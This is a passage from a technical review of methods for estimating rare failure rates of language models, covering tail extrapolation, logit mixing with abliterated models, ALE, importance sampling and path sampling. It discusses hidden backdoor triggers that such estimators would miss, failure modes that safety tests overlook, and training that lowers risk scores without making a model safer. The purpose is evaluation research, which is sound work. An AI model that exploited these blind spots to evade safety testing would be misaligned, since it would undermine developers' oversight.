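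Wu and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide networks of a fixed depth, this method can reach a given accuracy faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The advantage was even greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the same arithmetic as N direct samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) with a relative error below 30%. N direct samples would have about a 1% chance of containing an event that rare.

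Wu and colleagues also trained one small network to imitate another by minimising an estimate of this kind. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks.

These results don't yet carry over to trained networks. Activations stay close to a bell curve when the weights are random, but training can create specific departures from it that matter much more. The Alignment Research Center suspects the estimator will need "advice", meaning extra information about which departures to track. The center hopes to update this advice at each step of training, but has not shown how to do this for a language model.

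The evidence from language models is also much narrower than the argument it is meant to support. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were strings of independent tokens, and the failure was a single token, which a developer could block with a filter. A harmful plan takes many tokens and may involve tools. Wu and Hilton suggest counting such a failure when a second model answers "yes" to a question about the reply. The network to analyse would then include the second model. Nobody has tried this with QLD or GA-AMLS.

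Neither method has been tested on a hidden trigger like the one in the 2032 example, and both would probably miss it. They extrapolate from the final activations on ordinary inputs. If the part of the network that recognises 2032 stays inactive on all 65,536 of those inputs, the final activations contain no trace of it. Hilton says the methods the Center hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers, where such a mechanism might be visible, but also that an estimator may be unable to find a hidden trigger efficiently unless the advice identifies it.

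## Extrapolating from conditions where failures are common

The activation-based methods fit a curve to numbers inside the model. Other researchers measure how the failure rate changes across conditions where failures are common enough to measure easily, then extend that trend to the conditions they care about. If the trend is regular, a tester can estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ without seeing the target model fail.

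Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts, from a small test to a large deployment. Two methods from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and extrapolate across models, from a less safe version to the target model.

### From few prompts to many

A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no failures, but some of the prompts will have come closer to failure than others. Jones and colleagues measure this with each prompt's elicitation probability. Writing pᵢ for the elicitation probability of prompt i, they convert it to a score:

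ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ).

The score is −2.63 for a probability of 10⁻⁶, −2.22 for 10⁻⁴ and 0.37 for 50%. It can be any real number, so any extrapolated score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where the slope a is negative. A graph of ln S against the score then ends in a straight line.

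This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the highest draw exceeds x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in x. The share of single draws above x is smaller by a constant factor, so its logarithm is a straight line with the same slope. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type here by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power law when developers add computation. They compare drawing more prompts to doing more optimisation, which is a reason to try the line but not a proof that it fits.

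To fit the line, the tester ranks the M test prompts by score and takes i/(M + 1) as the share of prompts above the i-th highest. Ordinary least squares on the ten highest scores then gives a and b. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds, so the tester sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The equation printed in the paper has −b where this one has +b. The minus sign is an error, because it doesn't follow from the previous line of the derivation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

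Suppose a tester measures 999 prompts. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the eight between them lie on the line that joins them. The line passes through a share of 0.01 at a score of −2.63 and a share of 0.001 at −2.22, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.51 and

ψ = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41,

which converts to a probability of 1.7%. (With the sign as printed, the forecast would be 99.6%.) In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln pᵢ for the riskiest prompt by 1.5. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the scores followed a bell curve through the same two points instead.

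| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability, straight line | Highest elicitation probability, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 14% |

The line also gives the failure probability p for a randomly chosen prompt. Here p is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and more than 90% of it comes from prompts riskier than any the tester measured. The forecast of p therefore depends almost entirely on the part of the line that extends beyond the data.

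### Forecasts for dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. In most of the experiments, "failure" meant that the tested model wrote one particular dangerous sentence, whose probability they could calculate without any rollouts.

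When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 prompts, this fell to 72%. They compared the straight line with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

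| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in n prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50, even though 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The remaining 28% must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

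The straight line gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Schwarzer and Niekum say the line tends to overestimate because the fitted scores rise too quickly as n grows. This happens because, on a logarithmic scale, the true share of prompts above the highest test score is usually smaller than the assumed 1/(M + 1). They warn against treating this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail, the number of scores in the fit and how far the forecast extrapolates.

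A line fitted to ten points also has considerable random error, even when the tail is perfectly straight. In the worked example, a typical error would make the rise in score per tenfold increase a third too small or too large, which would change the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%.

Because the fixed sentence is a weak proxy for harm, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which any reply containing a key term counted as a failure. They had to sample 100 replies to each prompt, or 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability rose above 50%.

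These failures were much more common than the ones in the running example. A budget of 10,000 rollouts would cover 100 prompts with 100 replies each. If every elicitation probability were below 10⁻⁴, most such tests would find no failures, so every estimated score would be minus infinity and there would be nothing to fit. The method can forecast rare failures from a small budget only when the tester can calculate elicitation probabilities without counting failures, or estimate them by a method such as importance sampling.

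Angell and colleagues took the second route. They used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities of 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the risk from the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability above 10%, a hundred new prompts have a 63% chance of including one. The predictions were accurate, but they involved less extrapolation. Angell and colleagues took F directly from the test prompts without fitting a tail, so the formula gives zero for any τ above the highest estimate in the test. They also split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups.

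Forecasts like these can help even when they are rough. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether a red team should get many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Using the forecast led to the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecast's accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

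### When the riskiest prompts leave the line

Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee that the tail stays straight as far as the tester wants to extend it. Maxima drawn from a bell curve tend towards the Gumbel type, yet the bell curve's tail never becomes straight. The bend matters less as the test grows, if the deployment stays a fixed multiple of the test's size. But a developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion prompts from users is extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three.

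Schwarzer and Niekum show that two things besides random noise can make the forecast wrong. One is curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The other is a rare, risky kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test, which always biases the forecast downward.

They then tried the forecast on 85,601 real English prompts that WildChat, a public collection of chats, marks as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and fitted the line to tests of just 44 prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with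 no consistent trend with model size.

This is a harder test than forecasting from 900 prompts, and the forecasts don't always err in the same direction. Schwarzer and Niekum also forecast five other properties of WildChat conversations, such as the length of the reply and its toxicity according to a classifier, using tests of 5,000 prompts. For four of the five, the average forecast was too high. They suspect that some of these scores have a ceiling that the riskiest deployment prompts come close to but the test prompts don't, so the extrapolated line continues past it.

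Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the line fits. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, make the forecast, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small Qwen model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of forecasts on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

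A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum normally prevent this by blocking any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score. As with activation-based estimates, training could also lower the score without making the model safer, for example by moving the leak to later in the reply. They audited longer replies for such leaks and found none.

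### From a less safe model to the target model

A developer can look for a trend across models on a single prompt. Developers usually have versions of a model with less safety training, and these fail often enough to measure. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri build a series of intermediate models between such a version and the target model.

They do this by mixing the two models' logits (next-token scores). At each step of a reply, they run both models on the text so far and compute

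mixed logits = α × (target's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits).

They sample the next token from the result and repeat. The result is the target model when α is 1 and the less safe model when α is 0. In their experiment, the target was Qwen 3 4B and the less safe model was an "abliterated" copy, from which somebody had removed the activation direction associated with refusing.

They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a roughly straight line as α rises, as long as the rate is below about 50%. This must happen when a reply's outcome depends on one choice between two tokens, such as "can" and "can't", because mixing the logits changes the log-odds of that choice exactly linearly, and for a rare event the odds are almost the same as the probability. Copying partial replies is also useless in this case. For longer replies with more ways to fail, the straight line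 is only an observation.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Starting at α = 0.95 and moving down in steps of 0.05, the tester samples ten replies at each value until at least half of them fail.
2. The tester moves back towards 1 and samples more replies at each value, between 13 and 100 in the experiment, until a value produces no failures.
3. The tester fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extends it to α = 1.

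Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, and that the mixed model fails 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.1 increase in α, so it reaches 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. With 5,000 rollouts at each of the two values, the tester would see about 500 failures at α = 0.6 and 50 at α = 0.7. If the log of the failure rate is linear in α, the resulting estimate is typically within a factor of about 1.8 of the truth. The same 10,000 rollouts from the target model would produce 0.1 failures on average.

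Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark. They kept the requests with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 rollouts, then split these into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts. The extrapolated rates distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

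This shows that the method ranks prompts well, which helps a developer decide what to fix, but not that the estimated rates are accurate. If every estimate were a hundred times too high, the ranking and the score would be the same.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) did measure the accuracy of the estimated failure rates, and they reduced the labelled measurements to a single batch. Their main example is a model that writes code to compare two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use a secure comparison instead and wanted to estimate the failure rate before and after fine-tuning.

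Both rates are low, so a path between the two models would never reach a point where failures are common. ALE continues the path past the original model. Let d(u) be the log-probability of token u under the original model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. ALE samples each token with probability

p_t(u) ∝ p_original(u) × exp(t × d(u)).

At t = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at t = 0 it is the original. Positive values of t go past the original in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, so a failure that the fine-tuning suppressed becomes more common as t increases.

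The tester then has to choose a value of t at which to measure. If t is too low, there are few failures. If it is too high, nearly every reply fails and the curve flattens. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable point without labelling anything. At each value of t, they sample 128 replies and compute how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (This is the average, over the sampled replies, of the log of the reply's probability at t divided by its probability under the original model.)

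If the only change were that replies failed more often, the divergence would depend only on the failure rate at t and the original failure rate q. It would level off at −ln q once every reply failed (9.2 for q = 10⁻⁴). The plateau therefore gives a rough value for q, and the divergence at each t gives a rough failure rate. In reality, the mix of failing replies also changes, so these rates are too crude to report. ALE uses only the shape of the curve. It picks the highest t that ends a stretch where the log of the rough failure rate rises at a steady slope.

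All the labels go to one batch of 1,024 replies at that point. The share that fail gives the failure rate there. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the failures, by a short argument. Let P(t) be the failure rate, which is the sum of p_t(y) over all replies y that count as failures. Define a reply's sensitivity as

G(y) = d ln p_t(y)/dt.

The derivative of p_t(y) is p_t(y) × G(y), because the derivative of any positive function is the function times the derivative of its logarithm. Adding up over the failing replies and dividing by P(t) gives

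d ln P(t)/dt = Σ [p_t(y)/P(t)] × G(y).

The bracket is the probability of reply y given that the reply is a failure. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average sensitivity of the failures. The tester can estimate this slope by averaging G over the random sample of failures already collected. G for one reply is a sum over its tokens. Each term is d for the chosen token minus the average d at that position, and both can be computed from the two models' probabilities.

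In the secret-token example, ALE chose t = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 replies failed. Suppose the average sensitivity of those failures were 1.71. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so the estimate would be

(124/1,024) × exp(−5.5 × 1.71) ≈ 10⁻⁵.

An error of 0.1 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 1.7. The same batch also gives the original model's rate, so it can show whether the fine-tuning helped, which two thousand rollouts from each model can't do because they typically contain no failures.

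### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates. Most of the rates were below 1%, and the lowest was a few in 100,000. Twenty-nine came from one-line expressions and 12 from complete functions in a secure-coding benchmark. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, and the median error was about 1.4-fold on both kinds of task. Some of the direct counts needed more than 100,000 rollouts.

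Each batch of 1,024 labels was usually used to estimate two of these rates. For the one-line expressions, finding the measuring point also took about 2,600 unlabelled replies per case, so the saving is larger for a tester whose main expense is labelling. In a wider comparison that included rarer failures, direct sampling with 1,024 labels per rate found no failures for 30 of 49 rates.

The slope from a single batch also gave more accurate estimates than a line fitted through several. When Reichherzer and colleagues divided the same number of labels among four values of t and fitted a line, as Pernice and Aranguri do, the median error was 2.1-fold, compared with 1.35-fold for ALE on the same 32 rates. With only 256 labels, ALE was within a factor of three for 39 of the 49 rates in the wider comparison.

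Among the complete functions, the worst estimates were one about eight times too low and one five times too high. The direct counts are also uncertain. One reference rate of 10⁻⁴ comes from five failures in 50,000 rollouts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The evidence covers one model, short pieces of code and fixed prompts, and the fine-tuning targeted the failure being measured. Most failures that worry developers don't have a training run aimed at them alone. ALE also needs the full token probabilities of both models. Developers have these for their own models, as does anyone with the weights of both versions, but an auditor with text-only access does not.

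### Nothing keeps the line straight

Moving the measuring point shows how much ALE depends on the line. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved it up by one unit of t, towards the region where most replies fail, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. For one coding task, ALE itself chose a point where 698 of 1,024 replies failed, and its estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the replies in the batch fail, but its designers added that rule after collecting the direct counts for this task.

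That rule detects a bend near the measuring point but not one further along the path. Suppose that, in the mixed model that fails 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the log failure rate falls slightly faster or slower with each further step.

| Weight on the target (α) | Fall speeds up | Straight line | Fall slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
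| 0.8 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 1.0 (target model) | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

A careful tester might run another 5,000 rollouts at α = 0.8 to check. The expected number of failures is three, five or eight, depending on the column, so a count of five would be plausible in all three cases, even though the target's failure rates differ by a factor of 250. The usual error bars would not reveal the problem either, because they measure the scatter of the points around the line and are calculated as if the line were right.

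ALE can estimate the curvature of the log failure rate at the measuring point from the same batch. The curvature there equals the variance of G among the failures minus the token-level variance of d, summed over each reply and averaged over the failures. These two terms have opposite effects on the curvature but need not cancel. Even if the curvature is zero at the measuring point, it may not be zero along the rest of the path. If its magnitude never exceeds C, it can change the log of the estimate by up to CΔ²/2, where Δ is the distance to the target. Over 5.5 units, a curvature of 0.1 allows an error of a factor of 4.5.

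A tester can check the nearer part of a fitted line against existing measurements, for instance by fitting it to 100 of 1,000 prompts and predicting the highest score among the rest. Passing that check is encouraging, but the trend may change further out. For the log-probability of harmful tokens in WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum always made forecasts for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. Their average forecast was too low when they had tested 1,000 prompts, nearly right at 5,000 and too high at 25,000.

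## Do the methods miss some kinds of failure?

Testers who use importance sampling or extrapolation study failures that someone has deliberately made common by steering the model, retraining it or mixing it with a less safe one. The target model's own failures may look different. If a reply can fail in several ways, a change that makes one kind of failure common may leave another as rare as before, or make it rarer.

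In principle, the weights in importance sampling correct for any change in the mix of failures. But the correction holds only on average over many tests, and a tester usually runs only one test.

### Two failure modes and one proposal

Suppose the p of 10⁻⁵ in the running example comes from two failure modes, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶. The tester's proposal produces A in 10% of its replies but B in only one in a billion.

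| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Weight of each failure | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 |
| Expected number in 1,000 rollouts | 100 | 0.000001 |

Nearly every run of 1,000 rollouts contains about 100 failures of mode A and none of mode B, so it gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the true rate. The effective sample size is about 100, and the standard error calculated from the run is about 9.5% of the estimate, giving a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 6 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate is well outside this interval, and repeating the run usually gives a similar estimate.

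The estimator is still unbiased. About one run in a million includes a failure of mode B, and its weight of 5,000 raises that run's estimate to about 5, though a probability can't exceed 1. Averaged over all runs, these failures add exactly the missing 5 × 10⁻⁶. The true relative error of a single run is 50,000%, compared with 1,000% for direct sampling with the same number of rollouts.

Extrapolation has a similar problem. If every failure at the measuring point is of mode A, the line describes only how mode A becomes rarer, not how mode B does. The problem can be worse for the activation-splitting method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. It samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so if that distribution leaves out a mode, averaging over any number of runs will still miss it.

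### Failures that fine-tuning left behind

Reichherzer and colleagues found a real case much like this. One of their coding tasks was to convert a file from YAML, a common format for settings, to another format. The obvious mistake is to use a loader that can run code hidden in the file, so they fine-tuned the model to use a safe loader. They sampled two fine-tuned checkpoints directly and found 5 failures in 50,000 rollouts of one and 8 in 100,000 of the other. All 13 programs used the safe loader but failed the benchmark's security test because they didn't catch the error that a malicious file causes.

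The fine-tuning had nearly eliminated the mistake it targeted, so most remaining failures were of another kind. This could easily happen with safety training too. A proposal that reverses the training mainly brings back the failures the training removed, rather than those that remain in the target.

Making failures more common can also make this problem worse. Reichherzer and colleagues moved their importance-sampling proposals increasingly far from the target model when estimating 35 short-expression failure rates. At three units past the usual point, the median error was only 1.33-fold, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At two units, a single reply had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that same failure rate, and at three units that reply didn't appear in the 1,024 rollouts.

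### Reweighting against extrapolation

In their main comparison, Reichherzer and colleagues tested their method, ALE, against two versions of importance sampling. One reweights the same 1,024 replies that ALE uses for its extrapolation. The other labels a pilot batch of 128 replies at each candidate setting, then chooses a proposal using Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy rule.

Importance sampling with the pilot was the most accurate method on 29 failure rates for short expressions, where failures take a single form. Its median error was 1.19-fold, compared with 1.36-fold for extrapolation, but it used about four times as many labels. On 12 rates for complete functions, the three methods had similar median errors, between 1.30-fold and 1.42-fold. The large errors depended on coverage, the share of the target's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified models' failures. The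 table shows six of the 12 rates, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is an exact match.

| Task and directly counted rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same batch | Reweighting, with pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
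| Encryption, 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Key size, 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Extrapolation was closest for all five rates with coverage below 90%, and one of the importance-sampling estimates was closest for the other seven. One rare failure with a large weight dominated the estimate that was 11 times too high. The same thing happens more severely in the run in which mode B appears.

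Extrapolation's success at low coverage may be partly luck. Its slope comes from the failures in the amplified batch, so it probably can't measure a kind of failure that the batch hardly contains. For file conversion, its estimate was nearly right at one checkpoint and eight times too low at the next.

This is the fairest of the comparisons, because the methods were tested on the same models and prompts with the same rules for judging a failure, and the ALE paper reports where ALE lost. But the paper's coding tasks were hand-picked, favouring failures that take several forms. The paper also doesn't test the full method of Angell and colleagues, because it changes the model's logits and doesn't steer its activations. It acknowledges that steering might cover failures that its own approach rarely produces.

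Pernice and Aranguri had earlier compared their version of extrapolation with importance sampling. Extrapolation ranked the harmful requests better, but the version of importance sampling they tested was weak. It used the abliterated model alone as its proposal, without the mixing and early switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable over a long reply. Better ranking also doesn't show that extrapolation estimates rates more accurately.

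### Weighted Ensemble against learned proposals

Liu and colleagues compared their splitting method, Weighted Ensemble, with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. In the story test at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵, all three methods had the same budget. Estimates from single runs varied nearly twice as much with importance sampling as with the best version of Weighted Ensemble. The average estimate was 35% too high with importance sampling, compared with 4% with that version of Weighted Ensemble.

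Importance sampling also did badly on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Over five runs of 1,024 samples, its average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. Weighted Ensemble was off by 14% to 26%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Angell and colleagues, whose 1,000 samples from a proposal did as well as 10,000 direct samples on the same benchmark and model. The most likely explanation is that the proposal Liu and colleagues tested was poorly tuned. It was supposed to be unsafe, but it produced harmful disinformation in 2.34% of its replies, compared with 2.59% for the target, and hate and harassment in 1.88%, compared with 3.79%. Because the proposal failed less often than the target, the test doesn't show how well importance sampling can work.

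Liu and colleagues have a stronger result on changing the definition of failure. They set up each method to estimate how often a story scores at least 5 for toxicity, then reused the same samples for lower thresholds. Milder stories then counted as failures, and the proposals had not been built to produce those.

| Toxicity threshold | Reference probability | Error, twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Error, importance sampling | Error, Weighted Ensemble |
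|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 4.5 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 36% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 61% | 58% | 1.2% |

The Weighted Ensemble figures are for one of several ways of choosing its bins. Both rival methods underestimated the probability at every lowered threshold. The reference probabilities have relative errors of about 6% to 15%, so the small errors in the last column mean little, but a 58% underestimate is clearly too large to come from reference error alone.

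Liu and colleagues also prove that an ideal proposal for the original failure can never produce the newly added failures, so reusing its samples gives a biased estimate. Real proposals usually give every reply a nonzero probability, so the estimate is unbiased in theory but still too low in most runs, as in the two-mode example. This problem affects Weighted Ensemble much less because the target model generates every continuation.

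### Iterative unalignment against path sampling

The two competing methods at the lowest probabilities are iterative unalignment, which retrains a copy of the model as the proposal, and Dorman and colleagues' path sampling. Yang and colleagues, who invented iterative unalignment, tested it on five events in which GPT-2 Small writes a particular token within ten tokens. They allowed path sampling 1.38 times as much computing time as their own method, counting the time their method spent on training.

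| True probability | Iterative unalignment | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

Both methods used the same score to guide them towards the event, but Yang and colleagues ran path sampling with the same schedule of ten bias strengths for every event. For the two most common events, this schedule made the token only about 1.7 and 6 times as frequent as in ordinary sampling. Path sampling with this schedule fails below a probability of about 10⁻⁵, but a stronger bias might have found the rarer events.

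The contest also exposed a weakness in a standard check on path sampling. The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic compares the variation between several independent chains of samples with the variation within each chain. If the chains disagree, they probably haven't explored enough. But chains can also agree when they have all missed the event, and Yang and colleagues warn that such chains can pass the check.

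Direct sampling could not have supplied the true probabilities here, because measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% relative error would take about 10¹¹ replies. Yang and colleagues instead used their shortcut of adding up next-token probabilities, and extended it to events that need three words. Once a reply contains two of the words, the researchers add the probability of the third at each later position until it appears. With 512,000 replies, the shortcut measured a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of about 7%, compared with about 125% for direct counting.

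Yang and colleagues left the method of Angell and colleagues out of their comparison because tuning its proposal distribution requires examples of the failure. So nobody has yet compared fully tuned versions of the leading methods on the same failures.

### Partial remedies

The simplest protection is to draw some whole replies from the target model itself. If half the rollouts come from the target and the tester calculates weights for the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. In the two-mode example, this removes the absurd estimate of 5 and brings the relative error down to that of direct sampling. It doesn't reveal mode B, because 99.75% of runs still contain no failure of that kind. The tester would need about 400,000 rollouts to expect one. (What such a mixture costs as a guarantee is a separate matter.)

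Using several proposals helps more, if at least one of them produces the missing mode. Suppose the tester adds a second proposal that produces B in 1% of its replies, and takes 500 rollouts from each. The pooled sample contains about 50 failures of mode A and 5 of mode B, and the weighted estimate is about 10⁻⁵, the true rate. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make an unsafe model. Proposals made in different ways are less likely to all miss the same mode than proposals that use the same steering at different strengths.

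Comparing the proposals' separate estimates is a poor substitute for pooling them. If the second proposal almost never produces A, each proposal gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimates agree even though each misses half the risk. A tester should therefore compare the failures each proposal finds as well as the estimates.

ALE has a built-in check of this sort, because the same batch provides both an extrapolated and a reweighted estimate. For the rarer encryption failure in the table, the two differ a hundredfold, which is an obvious warning. But for file conversion at 8 × 10⁻⁵, they differ only threefold, although both are far too low. A disagreement also doesn't show which estimate to trust. In the other encryption case, they differ fourfold, but the reweighted estimate is nearly right.

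The pilot batch also needs to be large enough. In a separate test on six cases, Reichherzer and colleagues used 32 pilot rollouts per setting and had a 95th-percentile error of 1.84-fold. With 16 per setting, two pilots missed an important form of failure, and the error rose to 4.52-fold.

If a red team independently finds a failing reply, the tester can check for a gap by computing the reply's probability under the target and under the proposal. A failure of mode B would have a weight 100 million times that of the failures already in the sample. Random rollouts from the target can also reveal a gap, as Uesato and colleagues suggested for their agents, but 10,000 of them have only a 5% chance of containing a failure of mode B. Neither check helps with a kind of failure that nobody has found.

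When researchers compare methods by average squared error, underestimates count for little. An estimate of zero adds 1 to the relative squared error, while one that is ten times too high adds 81. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, Yang and colleagues found that their estimates were scattered and far too low, yet the improvement over direct sampling, measured by squared error, was larger than for any other token. They now report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. On this measure, an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

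This measure reveals persistent underestimation only when the true probability is known. Even then, estimates that miss half the risk can still meet its accuracy standard. In the two-mode example, 95% of runs are within a factor of about 2.4 of the true rate, well within the factor of ten that Yang and colleagues use most often.

### A test with planted failures

In all these contests, the organisers had designed one of the methods and chosen the failures. In a more convincing test, an organiser would plant several unrelated kinds of failure at known rates without telling the methods' designers what the failures are. The designers would get the model, the judge and a fixed budget, and submit their estimates before learning the true rates.

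The organiser could set the failure rates exactly by combining two models. Before each reply, a hidden random draw would almost always select an ordinary model, but one time in a million it would select a model that always fails in one particular way. Bayes' rule gives the combination's next-token probabilities, so methods that use only these probabilities could run on it. Methods that steer activations or retrain the weights need a single network with the failures trained into it. The organiser would then have to measure the failure rates, either with a very large direct sample or by making each planted failure contain a known token.

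Several versions of the model would be more informative than one. If the organiser adds a second failure mode that doubles p and a method's estimate doesn't change, the method has missed that mode. A version with almost no failures would test whether the method overestimates, since an extrapolated line gives a positive rate even if the target never fails. Some planted failures should be unrelated to the model's safety training, because the file-conversion case suggests those are the easiest to miss. Even then, a good result would apply only to the kinds of failure the organiser thought to plant.

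## Do judge errors and unrepresentative prompts outweigh sampling error?

Even a method that covers every kind of failure will give the wrong estimate if the judge mislabels replies or if the test prompts differ from those real users send. Adding rollouts reduces sampling error but doesn't remove these two errors, which may be larger.

### A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand

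Suppose p is 10⁻⁵ and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless replies. The share of replies it flags is

10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00101.

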